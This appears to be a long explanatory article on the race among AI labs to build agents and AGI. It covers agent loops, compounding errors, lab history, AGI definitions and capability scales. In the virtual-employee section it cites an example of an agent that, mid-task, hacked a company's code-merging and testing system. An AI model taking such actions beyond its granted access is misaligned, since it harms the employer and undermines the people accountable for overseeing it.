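# The race among AI labs to build agents and AGI that can do most human jobs

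## What labs mean by agents, virtual employees and AGI

A handful of companies are competing to build AI systems that can do most of the work people are paid to do. They sell early versions as agents, which are programs that carry out software and office tasks with little supervision, and increasingly as "virtual employees" or "AI co-workers". Their stated goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Companies use these terms loosely, and some of the disagreement about their progress is about definitions.

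The best-known competitors are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the agent Codex), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Microsoft, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Chinese labs such as DeepSeek are also competing. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a group that measures what AI models can do, cites statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek that they intend to build AGI.

### How an agent works

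A chatbot replies to a user's message, and the user does whatever comes next. It writes the reply with a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of it. An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop with tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The software around the model, called the scaffold, sends it the user's instruction and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

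Suppose an accounts department wants to check a cleaning firm's June invoice:

1. An employee sets the goal: compare this invoice with the contract and flag anything wrong.
2. The model drafts a plan: read the invoice, find the agreed rate, compare the two.
3. It requests the invoice file. The scaffold returns the text: 120 hours at €32, total €3,840.
4. It requests a search of the contract. The agreed rate is €30 an hour, rising to €32 in July, so the supplier has charged the new rate a month early.
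5. With one error found, the model requests the building's sign-in log as well. The log shows 112 hours. At €30 that makes €3,360, and the agent drafts a query to the supplier about the missing €480 and reports back.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, distinguishes "workflows", in which the programmer fixes the path in advance, from agents, in which the model chooses its own next step. Nobody programmed the fifth step in the example above, and a workflow that compared only rates would have missed the eight hours.

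An agent's output is also more than text. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is often the files it has changed, and the closing message only signals that the work is done. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. Each result adds to the text sent back to the model, so a long task can exceed the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version and continues from there.

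### The arithmetic of long tasks

An agent can make a mistake on each pass through the loop. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% reliability per step, it would complete a 20-step task 36% of the time, compared with about 82% at 99% reliability.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
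|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success, so an agent that finishes half of its one-hour tasks would finish a quarter of its two-hour tasks. Real agents roughly followed this curve, at least at first, though Ord called the evidence only suggestive.

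The assumption of a constant failure rate has not held up well. It implies that the tasks an agent finishes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it finishes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long, which means agents failed at short tasks more often than they would at a constant rate. In 2026, Ord himself concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

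An agent's failure rate may only appear to fall as a run goes on, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). If an agent is hopeless at one kind of task and nearly faultless at another, pooling the two makes the failure rate seem to fall because the hopeless runs drop out early, even though no single run gets safer. Researchers can test whether the decline is real by running the same task repeatedly, but not by plotting success rates against task length. The answer matters to companies that buy agents, because a second attempt helps against random slips but not with a task the agent cannot do.

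The bigger weakness in the simple calculation is that it assumes nothing catches the errors. If an agent errs on 5% of its steps, but a check finds and repairs four out of five of those errors in time, its effective reliability per step rises from 95% to 99%. Its chance of success over twenty steps then rises from 36% to 82%, with no improvement in the model's first attempts.

How often agents repair their own errors depends heavily on the model and the setting. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured this for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two tests of multi-step tool use. Most runs contained at least one error (79% on one test, 96% on the other). The model later recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that contained any. Recovery at the 19% rate would raise the twenty-step figure only modestly, from 36% to about 44%. Larger models may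 well do better.

An agent's early mistakes can also lead to later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that 20%, 48% and 33% of failures on three agent tests resembled a pattern in which earlier mistakes in the text led the model into later ones. The researchers classified the failures by hand and concede that judging single steps on such tasks is subjective. Still, this pattern breaks the assumption that errors are independent. That makes no difference if the first error is fatal, but an error that can be repaired has to be repaired early, before the agent builds on it.

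Asking the model whether it is sure is a poor way to catch its errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that self-correction without any outside signal does not reliably improve accuracy and can reduce it. In one comparison the survey cites, the weakest of three models corrected 27% of its own errors and the strongest only 17%. Evidence from outside the model, such as a tool's result or the outcome of running code, does help. Anthropic calls this evidence "ground truth". Coding suited agents early partly because software comes with automated tests, whereas a badly judged email to a supplier produces no error message. In the invoice example, recomputing the total from the sign-in log is a much stronger check than having the model reread its own note.

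After finding an error, an agent may also need to undo changes it has already made. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved matching snapshots of the agent's text history and working environment, so that the agent could return to an earlier state and try again knowing what had failed. Success rates rose across several models and scaffolds. However, the method only works when the software can restore the environment. If an agent has paid the wrong supplier, for example, someone still has to ask for the money back.

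### From a task to a job

A task, such as comparing an invoice with a contract, has a beginning, an end and a result that somebody can check. A job combines many tasks with the work of deciding which ones need doing, dealing with the people involved and answering for the outcome. An accounts clerk also calls suppliers, settles disputes, decides which odd-looking invoices are worth investigating, and takes the blame when money goes missing.

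According to NDTV's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Google uses an agent to compare vendors' invoices with contracts, and the head of its business services unit said it can now review five times as many invoices. OpenAI employees use Codex in a similar way for billing complaints. The agent searches the records and finds the fault, and an employee reviews and confirms the result. In both cases the agent has taken over part of someone's work. If comparing invoices fills 60% of a clerk's hours and an agent does all of it, one clerk can handle two and a half times the volume. No test of the agent can show whether the employer will then want fewer clerks or more checking.

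A virtual employee is an agent that fills an ongoing role in a company. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, gave an early and fairly concrete description in April 2025, when he expected such workers within a year. In Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away*, he said that ordinary agents typically handle one specific task, such as responding to phishing alerts, while virtual employees would have their own memories, company roles, and corporate accounts and passwords, along with far more autonomy.

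Each of these adds something the bare loop lacks. Memory lets the agent apply in October what a manager told it in May. Ordinarily a model does not change as people use it, so the scaffold has to store notes and feed them back in. A role means the agent can start work without a fresh request each time. Accounts and permissions decide what it can reach, and also in whose name it acts. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* separates two cases: an agent can borrow a particular user's permissions and act on that person's behalf, or it can act under an identity of its own, with its own mailbox and a place in the organisation chart. (When the software company Lattice proposed putting bots in organisation charts in 2024, complaints made it back down, as Axios recalls.)

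Microsoft offers the separate user account for what it calls "long-term digital employees". Unlike the accounts Clinton describes, these cannot have passwords. The agent signs in through a parent identity that administrators control, and it can never hold a privileged administrator role.

Another question is who is accountable for what an agent does. Clinton's example was an agent that had been running for a couple of weeks and then, in the course of its task, hacked the system where the company merges and tests new code. A person who did that would face punishment. Microsoft requires each agent identity to have at least one human sponsor, who is accountable for the agent's purpose, decides whether it should continue and can disable it. The sponsor needs no technical control over how the agent works, and naming one does not settle who bears the loss when something goes wrong. *Accelerating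 the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, listed the problems still open in February 2026, including how to give an agent no more access than it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need, and how to tie each of its actions to a person who authorised it.

### Two families of AGI definition

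The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 for systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could be used in essentially any operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), credits the term to Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 and later co-founded DeepMind. Gubrud's definition covered both how a system compares with the human brain and what it can be used for, while later definitions have mostly kept only one of these criteria.

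OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI by its economic usefulness, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR lists cruder economic measures, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in world output. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI by cognitive ability. In the interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said it must have all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". He said it would have to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, and would also need physical skill.

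A system could meet OpenAI's definition and fail his if it did bookkeeping, contract review, programming, customer support and most other paid work better than the people now doing them, but never originated a scientific theory, which few jobs require. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a more modest cognitive standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten abilities. A system could meet that standard and fail OpenAI's, because it might know no more tax law or nursing practice than such an adult and would then do a great deal of valuable work less well than professionals. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that their score does not predict automation. They also reject profit as a sign of AGI, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

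The word "most" in OpenAI's definition is also unclear, because what counts as most work depends on the date at which the list of work is drawn up. More than half of England's people once worked in agriculture. Machines took over much of that work, but people moved into other occupations, and farm machinery does not perform most of today's economic activity.

Under OpenAI's Charter, AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but the Charter does not specify whether to use a list of valuable work from before AI or after it. Suppose desk work makes up 60% of the economy and AI comes to do all of it at almost no cost. Its price collapses, spending moves to things that still need human hands, and desk work shrinks to 5% of the economy. AI then outperforms people at most of the work on the old list, but nowhere near most of the work on the new one. Using the new list would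 hide an enormous change, but with the old list, fifty years of ordinary software automating one task after another could add up to "AGI" without anyone noticing. The old list seems the better guide to disruption, and the new one to whether people still have work to do.

Cognitive definitions of AGI also have problems. No single person meets Hassabis's standard, which covers achievements as different as Einstein's work and the founding of a school of painting. When Kantrowitz suggested that this sounded like superintelligence, Hassabis answered that individual humans had done each of these things. Burnell and colleagues, at Hassabis's own company, set a far lower bar. They compare a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, across ten faculties such as memory, attention and reasoning. They omit creativity because it is hard to isolate and measure.

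An average score can also hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 57% in 2025, with zero for storing new long-term memories, and they warn that even a system scoring 90% would suffer from a form of "amnesia" if it had that gap. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions, credits this approach with specifying precisely whom the machine has to match, and notes that it requires parity across the whole range of abilities, so one deep gap is enough to fail. The memory gap would be serious for a virtual employee, because a colleague who forgets every correction overnight is hard to keep in an ongoing role, however well they reason.

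Some researchers reject the idea of general intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American in 2024 (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*) that there is no such thing, artificial or natural, because different problems call for abilities that can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. She called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said the definition narrowed after robots kept failing at tasks such as doing laundry and turning doorknobs. AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection, which is close to a description of office work.

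In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, this time without defining AGI. He had earlier told Kantrowitz that the term was under-defined and that he would rather everyone agreed that AI had already passed the point of AGI. Hassabis said "absolutely not" when asked whether he agreed.

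## 2010 to 2024: from the founding of the labs to the first working agents

Demis Hassabis had been trying to build AGI at DeepMind for five years before OpenAI existed. OpenAI's founders started it largely because they did not want DeepMind to build AGI first. Anthropic and xAI began similarly, when people who had helped build OpenAI left and started competitors.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft

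Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010 to build the first AGI and apply it to science. In January 2014 they sold the company to Google for about $500 million, turning down a higher offer from Facebook, now Meta. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said they knew they were underselling, but he wanted Google's computing power because he thought it would get them to AGI sooner.

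In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. The exchange opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's replies.

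Musk told the story differently in court in April 2026, testifying that OpenAI existed because Google's Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, and OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes". The jury decided only that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so it did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins.

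The emails are better evidence of motive than testimony given eleven years later, and they support Musk's main point, that the founders feared Google. They are much weaker evidence about DeepMind. According to The Decoder, Nando de Freitas, who worked at DeepMind under Hassabis, called most of the emails' claims about it "absolute rubbish".

OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its founding statement (OpenAI, 2015), it promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and announced $1 billion in commitments. Musk had pushed for that figure because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He offered to cover whatever others did not, though by Roytburg's account he had donated at least $38 million by the time he left. OpenAI had to compete on pay for researchers from the start. On launch day,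 Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers", and the next day OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each.

The founders were also less committed to openness than they sounded. In the statement, they encouraged researchers to publish their work and said OpenAI would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later, a correspondent warned Musk that giving powerful AI away might be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to his co-founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment.

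By 2017 the founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money. Sutskever thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, according to emails that OpenAI later published. They discussed forming a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to run it and own most of the shares. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, objected in an email that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, whether under Hassabis or anyone else. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk stopped funding the project until they committed to staying, and the for-profit plan collapsed.

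On 31 January 2018 Musk declared OpenAI "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He saw no way out except a major expansion of OpenAI, the AI work at his car company Tesla, or both. Brockman answered the same day that he favoured expanding OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI must not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", but that it also needed its own chips, a massive data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020. Labs have argued for both caution and expansion ever since. On 1 February Musk backed a proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales would pay for the research. He left OpenAI's board later that month.

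In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, which limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and gave anything above that to the nonprofit. Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead.

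Microsoft (2019) described its partnership with OpenAI as founded on "shared values of trustworthiness and empowerment". In private, its executives were worried about falling behind. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, describes an email made public in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that he was "very, very worried" after comparing Google's ability to train models with Microsoft's. Microsoft had taken about six months to train one of its language models because its infrastructure was inadequate. Nadella copied in the finance chief and replied that this was why he wanted to do the deal.

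### How language models changed the route

In the plan Brockman laid out in January 2018, the "credible path" to AGI was self-play, in which programs improve by competing against copies of themselves. He did not expect AGI to come from language. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a world champion at Go in 2016, partly by training this way, and OpenAI was using self-play for the video game Dota. However, self-play needs fixed rules and a clear winner, which the work of an accounts department lacks.

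A language model learns by predicting what comes next in existing text. That text includes contracts, tax guidance and computer code, so as the model gets better at predicting, it learns something about each of them. A user can give the model a new task by describing it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could often translate a sentence or answer a question after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training.

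The improvement was predictable too. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error, *L*, fell smoothly as the computing used to train it, *C*, increased:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing therefore cuts the error by about 11%. The gain from each step is small, but the pattern held over many orders of magnitude, and a company could budget for it. The error measures only how well a model predicts text. The formula does not predict when a model will be able to check an invoice, so the labs were betting that useful abilities would keep appearing as the error fell.

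Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, also led the GPT-3 project. He left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first public announcement, that May, described research into making large AI systems more reliable and easier to steer. Big Technology reports that some in Silicon Valley see Amodei as a safety-minded leader and others as a "doomer" who wants to control AI and shut out competitors. Nobody has published the emails of Anthropic's founders, so their account of their motives is harder to check than OpenAI's. Whatever its founders' motives, a lab that wanted to study the most capable models had to raise enough money to train them.

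OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The underlying model was a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further by having people rank its answers and adjusting it towards the ones they preferred. The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. Labs had been competing over research and researchers, and now they were also competing for customers. Microsoft later invested at least another $10 billion in OpenAI, and Musk founded xAI in 2023.

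Google had done much of the underlying research. Google Brain, its other main AI group, had helped invent the transformer, the design behind all these models. But Google had no comparable product on the market, and Google Brain and DeepMind were developing large models separately. In April 2023 Google merged them as Google DeepMind, under Hassabis. He told Fortune that even Google, which DeepMind had joined in 2014 because it needed more computing power, did not have enough for two frontier projects, so everyone had to work on one, Gemini.

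### The first agents and how they failed

The first popular agents came from independent programmers. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. A user gave the program a name, a role and up to five goals. GPT-4 then wrote a plan, criticised it and chose a command, such as searching the web or saving a file. BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima published days later, kept a to-do list. After each task, the model added new tasks and reordered the list.

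These programs had the same basic loop as today's agents, but they rarely finished anything substantial. Suppose someone asked AutoGPT to compare the prices of five accounting packages. The version of GPT-4 that most developers could use handled about 8,000 tokens at once, or roughly 6,000 words. A few web pages would fill that, and the early results would drop out. The model might then search for the first package again because it no longer had any record of the first search. AutoGPT did save notes and retrieve those that seemed relevant, but if it retrieved the wrong one, it could still repeat the search.

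Goals got lost in a similar way. A model that read an article on choosing accounting software might add "research cloud security" to its list, then "compare encryption standards", and never return to the prices. Errors also compounded, as in the arithmetic of long tasks above. If the model misread a monthly price as an annual one, every later comparison used the wrong figure, and nothing in the loop checked it. Repeating steps was expensive too. OpenAI charged three cents per thousand tokens, so sending GPT-4 a full 8,000 tokens cost 24 cents, and fifty such steps cost about $12, even if they achieved nothing.

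To test these early agents, Zhou, Xu and colleagues built *WebArena* (2023), a set of working copies of websites, including a shop and a discussion forum, with 812 tasks to complete on them. Their best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%. When its instructions mentioned that some tasks might be impossible, the agent gave up on about 55% of the possible ones, wrongly declaring them impossible.

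*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) asked models to fix 2,294 real problems in open-source software, and judged the fixes by running the projects' own tests. The best model, Claude 2, solved about 2%. It had to write each fix in a single attempt, using files that a search had selected. In April 2024, some of the same researchers used a scaffold called SWE-agent to let GPT-4 Turbo open files, edit them and run the code, and the model solved 12.5%. The models differed, so the scaffold doesn't explain the whole gain, but being able to try something and see the result clearly helped.

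Later models have beaten these scores. OpenAI's Operator agent reached 58% on WebArena in January 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 81% of a cleaned-up, 500-problem version of SWE-bench that November. As of late 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and researchers learn little about them from either test.

### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

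In November 2023, when some people were calling ChatGPT an early AGI and others were dismissing it, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for rating AI systems. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general. The paper illustrates the scale with examples from 2023.

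| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | human workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
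| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, Deep Blue | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold | none yet (artificial superintelligence) |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on *most* non-physical tasks, so excelling in one field does not raise it. Suppose a model beats 95% of professionals on four kinds of office work, 55% on five others, and only 20% on a tenth. It would be a Competent AGI if nine out of ten counted as "most", but not an Expert one, because it reached that level on only four. In 2023 ChatGPT was already Competent at short essays and simple coding, but not at enough other tasks to be a Competent AGI. Systems are always compared with people who have the skill in question, so an agent that writes contracts has to match lawyers rather than the average adult.

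Morris and colleagues also wanted to rate systems by what they can do, even if nobody deploys them, since laws or public opposition might keep a capable system out of use. They placed OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming humans at most valuable work, at the Exceptional level. That seems too high for judging when AI could replace workers. An employer compares an agent with the clerk it could otherwise hire, who is rarely among the best 1%, so a cheap system could start replacing people at the Competent level.

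An agent's capability does not determine how much freedom it should have, so the paper has a separate scale for freedom. The last column lists the kind of system that the researchers thought would probably make each level workable.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Likely to need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | the human does everything | sketching with a pencil | nothing |
| 1: Tool | the human controls the task and automates parts of it | grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
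| 2: Consultant | AI takes a substantial role, but only when asked | summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | human and AI work as equals and coordinate goals | training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and the human guides it or does subtasks | AI-driven scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | autonomous personal assistant (none yet) | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

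A more capable system makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but not necessarily wise. A hospital could have an Expert AGI and still use it only as a consultant. The researchers also use "agent" in a much stricter sense than the companies' advertising does. In 2023, AutoGPT ran on an Emerging model and chose its own steps, but it could not act safely without continuous supervision or recognize when to ask a person, both of which the researchers expected of full autonomy.

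The scale's biggest gap is that nobody can apply it exactly, because Morris and colleagues proposed no test and left open which tasks to include and how many a system must pass. Whoever chooses the tasks can therefore move a model up or down a level, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the choice of tests and any later revisions remain tied to the lab that wrote the framework. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises another objection, raised by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel in 2025, that the scale allows a system to be only "narrow" or "general". They proposed five degrees of generality instead. Their version would suit office agents better, since an agent that handles all of a company's finance work but none of its sales is neither narrow nor general in any useful sense.

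### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI showed its own scale to employees in July 2024. The wording of the stages comes from Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), and the further details on reasoners and agents from Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward `human-level' problem solving*:

1. **Chatbots:** AI with conversational language.
2. **Reasoners:** human-level problem-solving. OpenAI meant basic problems, solved as well as someone with a doctorate could without any tools.
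3. **Agents:** systems that can take actions, for several days at a time on a user's behalf.
4. **Innovators:** AI that can aid in invention.
5. **Organizations:** AI that can do the work of an organization.

Executives said the company was at the first stage and close to the second. They called the scale a work in progress.

Google DeepMind's levels grade how well a system performs, while OpenAI's stages mostly describe the role it fills, and the last one describes a whole workforce. OpenAI's stages are therefore a better guide to what it intended to sell than to how close it was to building it. The order of the stages is also debatable. AutoGPT was already taking actions, though badly, before OpenAI had a reasoner, and plenty of people do reliable office work without being able to solve problems at doctoral level. The stages also have no pass mark, so it is easy to claim to have reached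 one. Axios suspected that the labs were replacing one vague term with several, since "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to define as AGI.

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that AGI does not appear on the scale. It could arrive at the fourth stage, the fifth or later. The omission mattered because OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, and the company's commercial terms with Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology.

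### Models that reason at length

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Earlier chatbots usually started answering straight away. They could work through a problem in steps if a user asked, but labs had not trained them intensively to do it well. Before answering, o1 wrote a long series of intermediate steps, most of them hidden from the user. It could break a problem into parts, try a method, notice a contradiction and start again.

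OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and its developers adjust it towards the successful ones. The company did not publish the full recipe, but the Chinese lab DeepSeek described a similar one for its R1 model in January 2025. The model attempts the same maths problem several times, and a program checks each final answer. Each attempt then gets a score that depends on how it did relative to the rest of the group:

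*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the steps in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. If checking a result tends to lead to correct answers, the model learns to check without anyone writing an example of it.

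OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's previous flagship. Its accuracy also rose when it worked longer on each problem. Labs could now improve performance by using more computing power on each answer, as well as in training.

Longer reasoning was attractive for agents because they would make fewer mistakes at each step and be more likely to catch those that remained. But the training worked best where a program could check the answer, so it suited mathematics and code better than most office work. Longer reasoning also cannot supply a missing fact. No matter how much a model reasons about the cleaning firm's invoice, it won't know how long the cleaners were in the building until it opens the sign-in log.

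### Models that use a computer

Early agents mostly worked through programming interfaces, which let one piece of software send requests to another. Plenty of office software has no such interface, or has one that covers only part of what a person can do on the screen, so agents often had trouble using it. On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", which let Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard.

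The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the user's instruction. The model identifies what is on the screen and returns an action, such as typing text or clicking at given pixel coordinates. The scaffold carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. To copy a figure from an old accounting program into a spreadsheet, Claude might need a dozen rounds. Anthropic said it had trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and that the skill carried over to others surprisingly well.

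Claude was still slow and unreliable at using a computer. On *OSWorld*, a test of everyday computer tasks that Xie and colleagues published in 2024, it completed 14.9% using screenshots alone. The next-best system completed 7.8%, and people completed about 72%. (In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version of the test.) Claude had trouble scrolling and dragging, and because it saw a series of still images, it could miss a notification that appeared briefly between them. While Anthropic was filming a coding demonstration, Claude stopped coding and began browsing photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

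## The promised benefits: cured diseases, a repaired climate, and what has come of them

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind justify building AGI partly by promising cures for most diseases, a fix for climate change and an economy with little scarcity. AI has already helped doctors and biologists, though mostly through specialised programs. No AI-designed drug has yet been approved.

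### What the labs' leaders promised

In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay published on his website in September 2024, Sam Altman predicted "massive prosperity" and wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away. In a sentence quoted by Capital Brief, he listed "fixing the climate" with founding a space colony and discovering all of physics as triumphs that will eventually become commonplace. He did not explain how AI would fix the climate. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) found his answers enthusiastic but short on specifics, and noted that OpenAI was reportedly about to raise $6 billion. Altman also warned that without enough chips and power plants, AI will be a scarce resource that countries fight over and mostly rich people use.

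A month later, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei was far more specific about what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives (he dislikes the term AGI). He predicted that medicine would prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness, and that the human lifespan might double to 150 years. He was less sure about the economy. His "dream scenario" was growth of 20% a year in developing countries, which he said would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. From his starting figure of about $2,000 per person, ten years of such growth gives about $12,400, close to China's level, but five years gives only about $5,000.

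Demis Hassabis made the broadest claim about disease, telling *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that its end could be within reach in the next decade (CBS News, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*). He also spoke of "radical abundance", meaning the elimination of scarcity. His timetable had loosened a little by February 2026, when *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quoted him expecting a golden era of discovery in "10, 15 years' time", with cures for major diseases and new materials for fusion or solar power. Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026) reported that he wrote in July 2026 that AGI could speed up drug discovery, produce new clean energy and perhaps stop resources from being the main limit on human progress.

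Amodei, by contrast, became more optimistic. On 10 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale, he told investors in a video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Ramesh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*). He had been more cautious in his essay, where he expected some rare cancers to persist, doubted that medicine could reverse existing damage from Alzheimer's, and listed heart disease under "improved treatment".

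The period forecast in the essay would also begin only when powerful AI arrived. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei expected this within a year or two, which would put the original forecast's due date between 2032 and 2038. The date has therefore hardly changed, but his statement to investors no longer includes the "if". Amodei had also warned in the essay against viewing practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms", but in the video he spoke of an "age of miracles".

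### Why Amodei expects a century of biology in a decade

Amodei's powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields. It can do anything a person can do remotely, and it works alone for days or weeks at a time. Millions of copies run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and argues from it roughly as follows:

1. A few discoveries drive biology. About one a year, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, accounts for more than half of all progress.
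2. A shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. The same few people often make several of them, and frequently years late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it.
3. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them in parallel.
4. The AI would be a "virtual biologist" rather than a tool for analysing data. It would choose the experiments, run them through robots or human assistants, and invent new methods.
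5. Discoveries would therefore come at least ten times as fast, and 50 to 100 years of progress would fit into five to ten.

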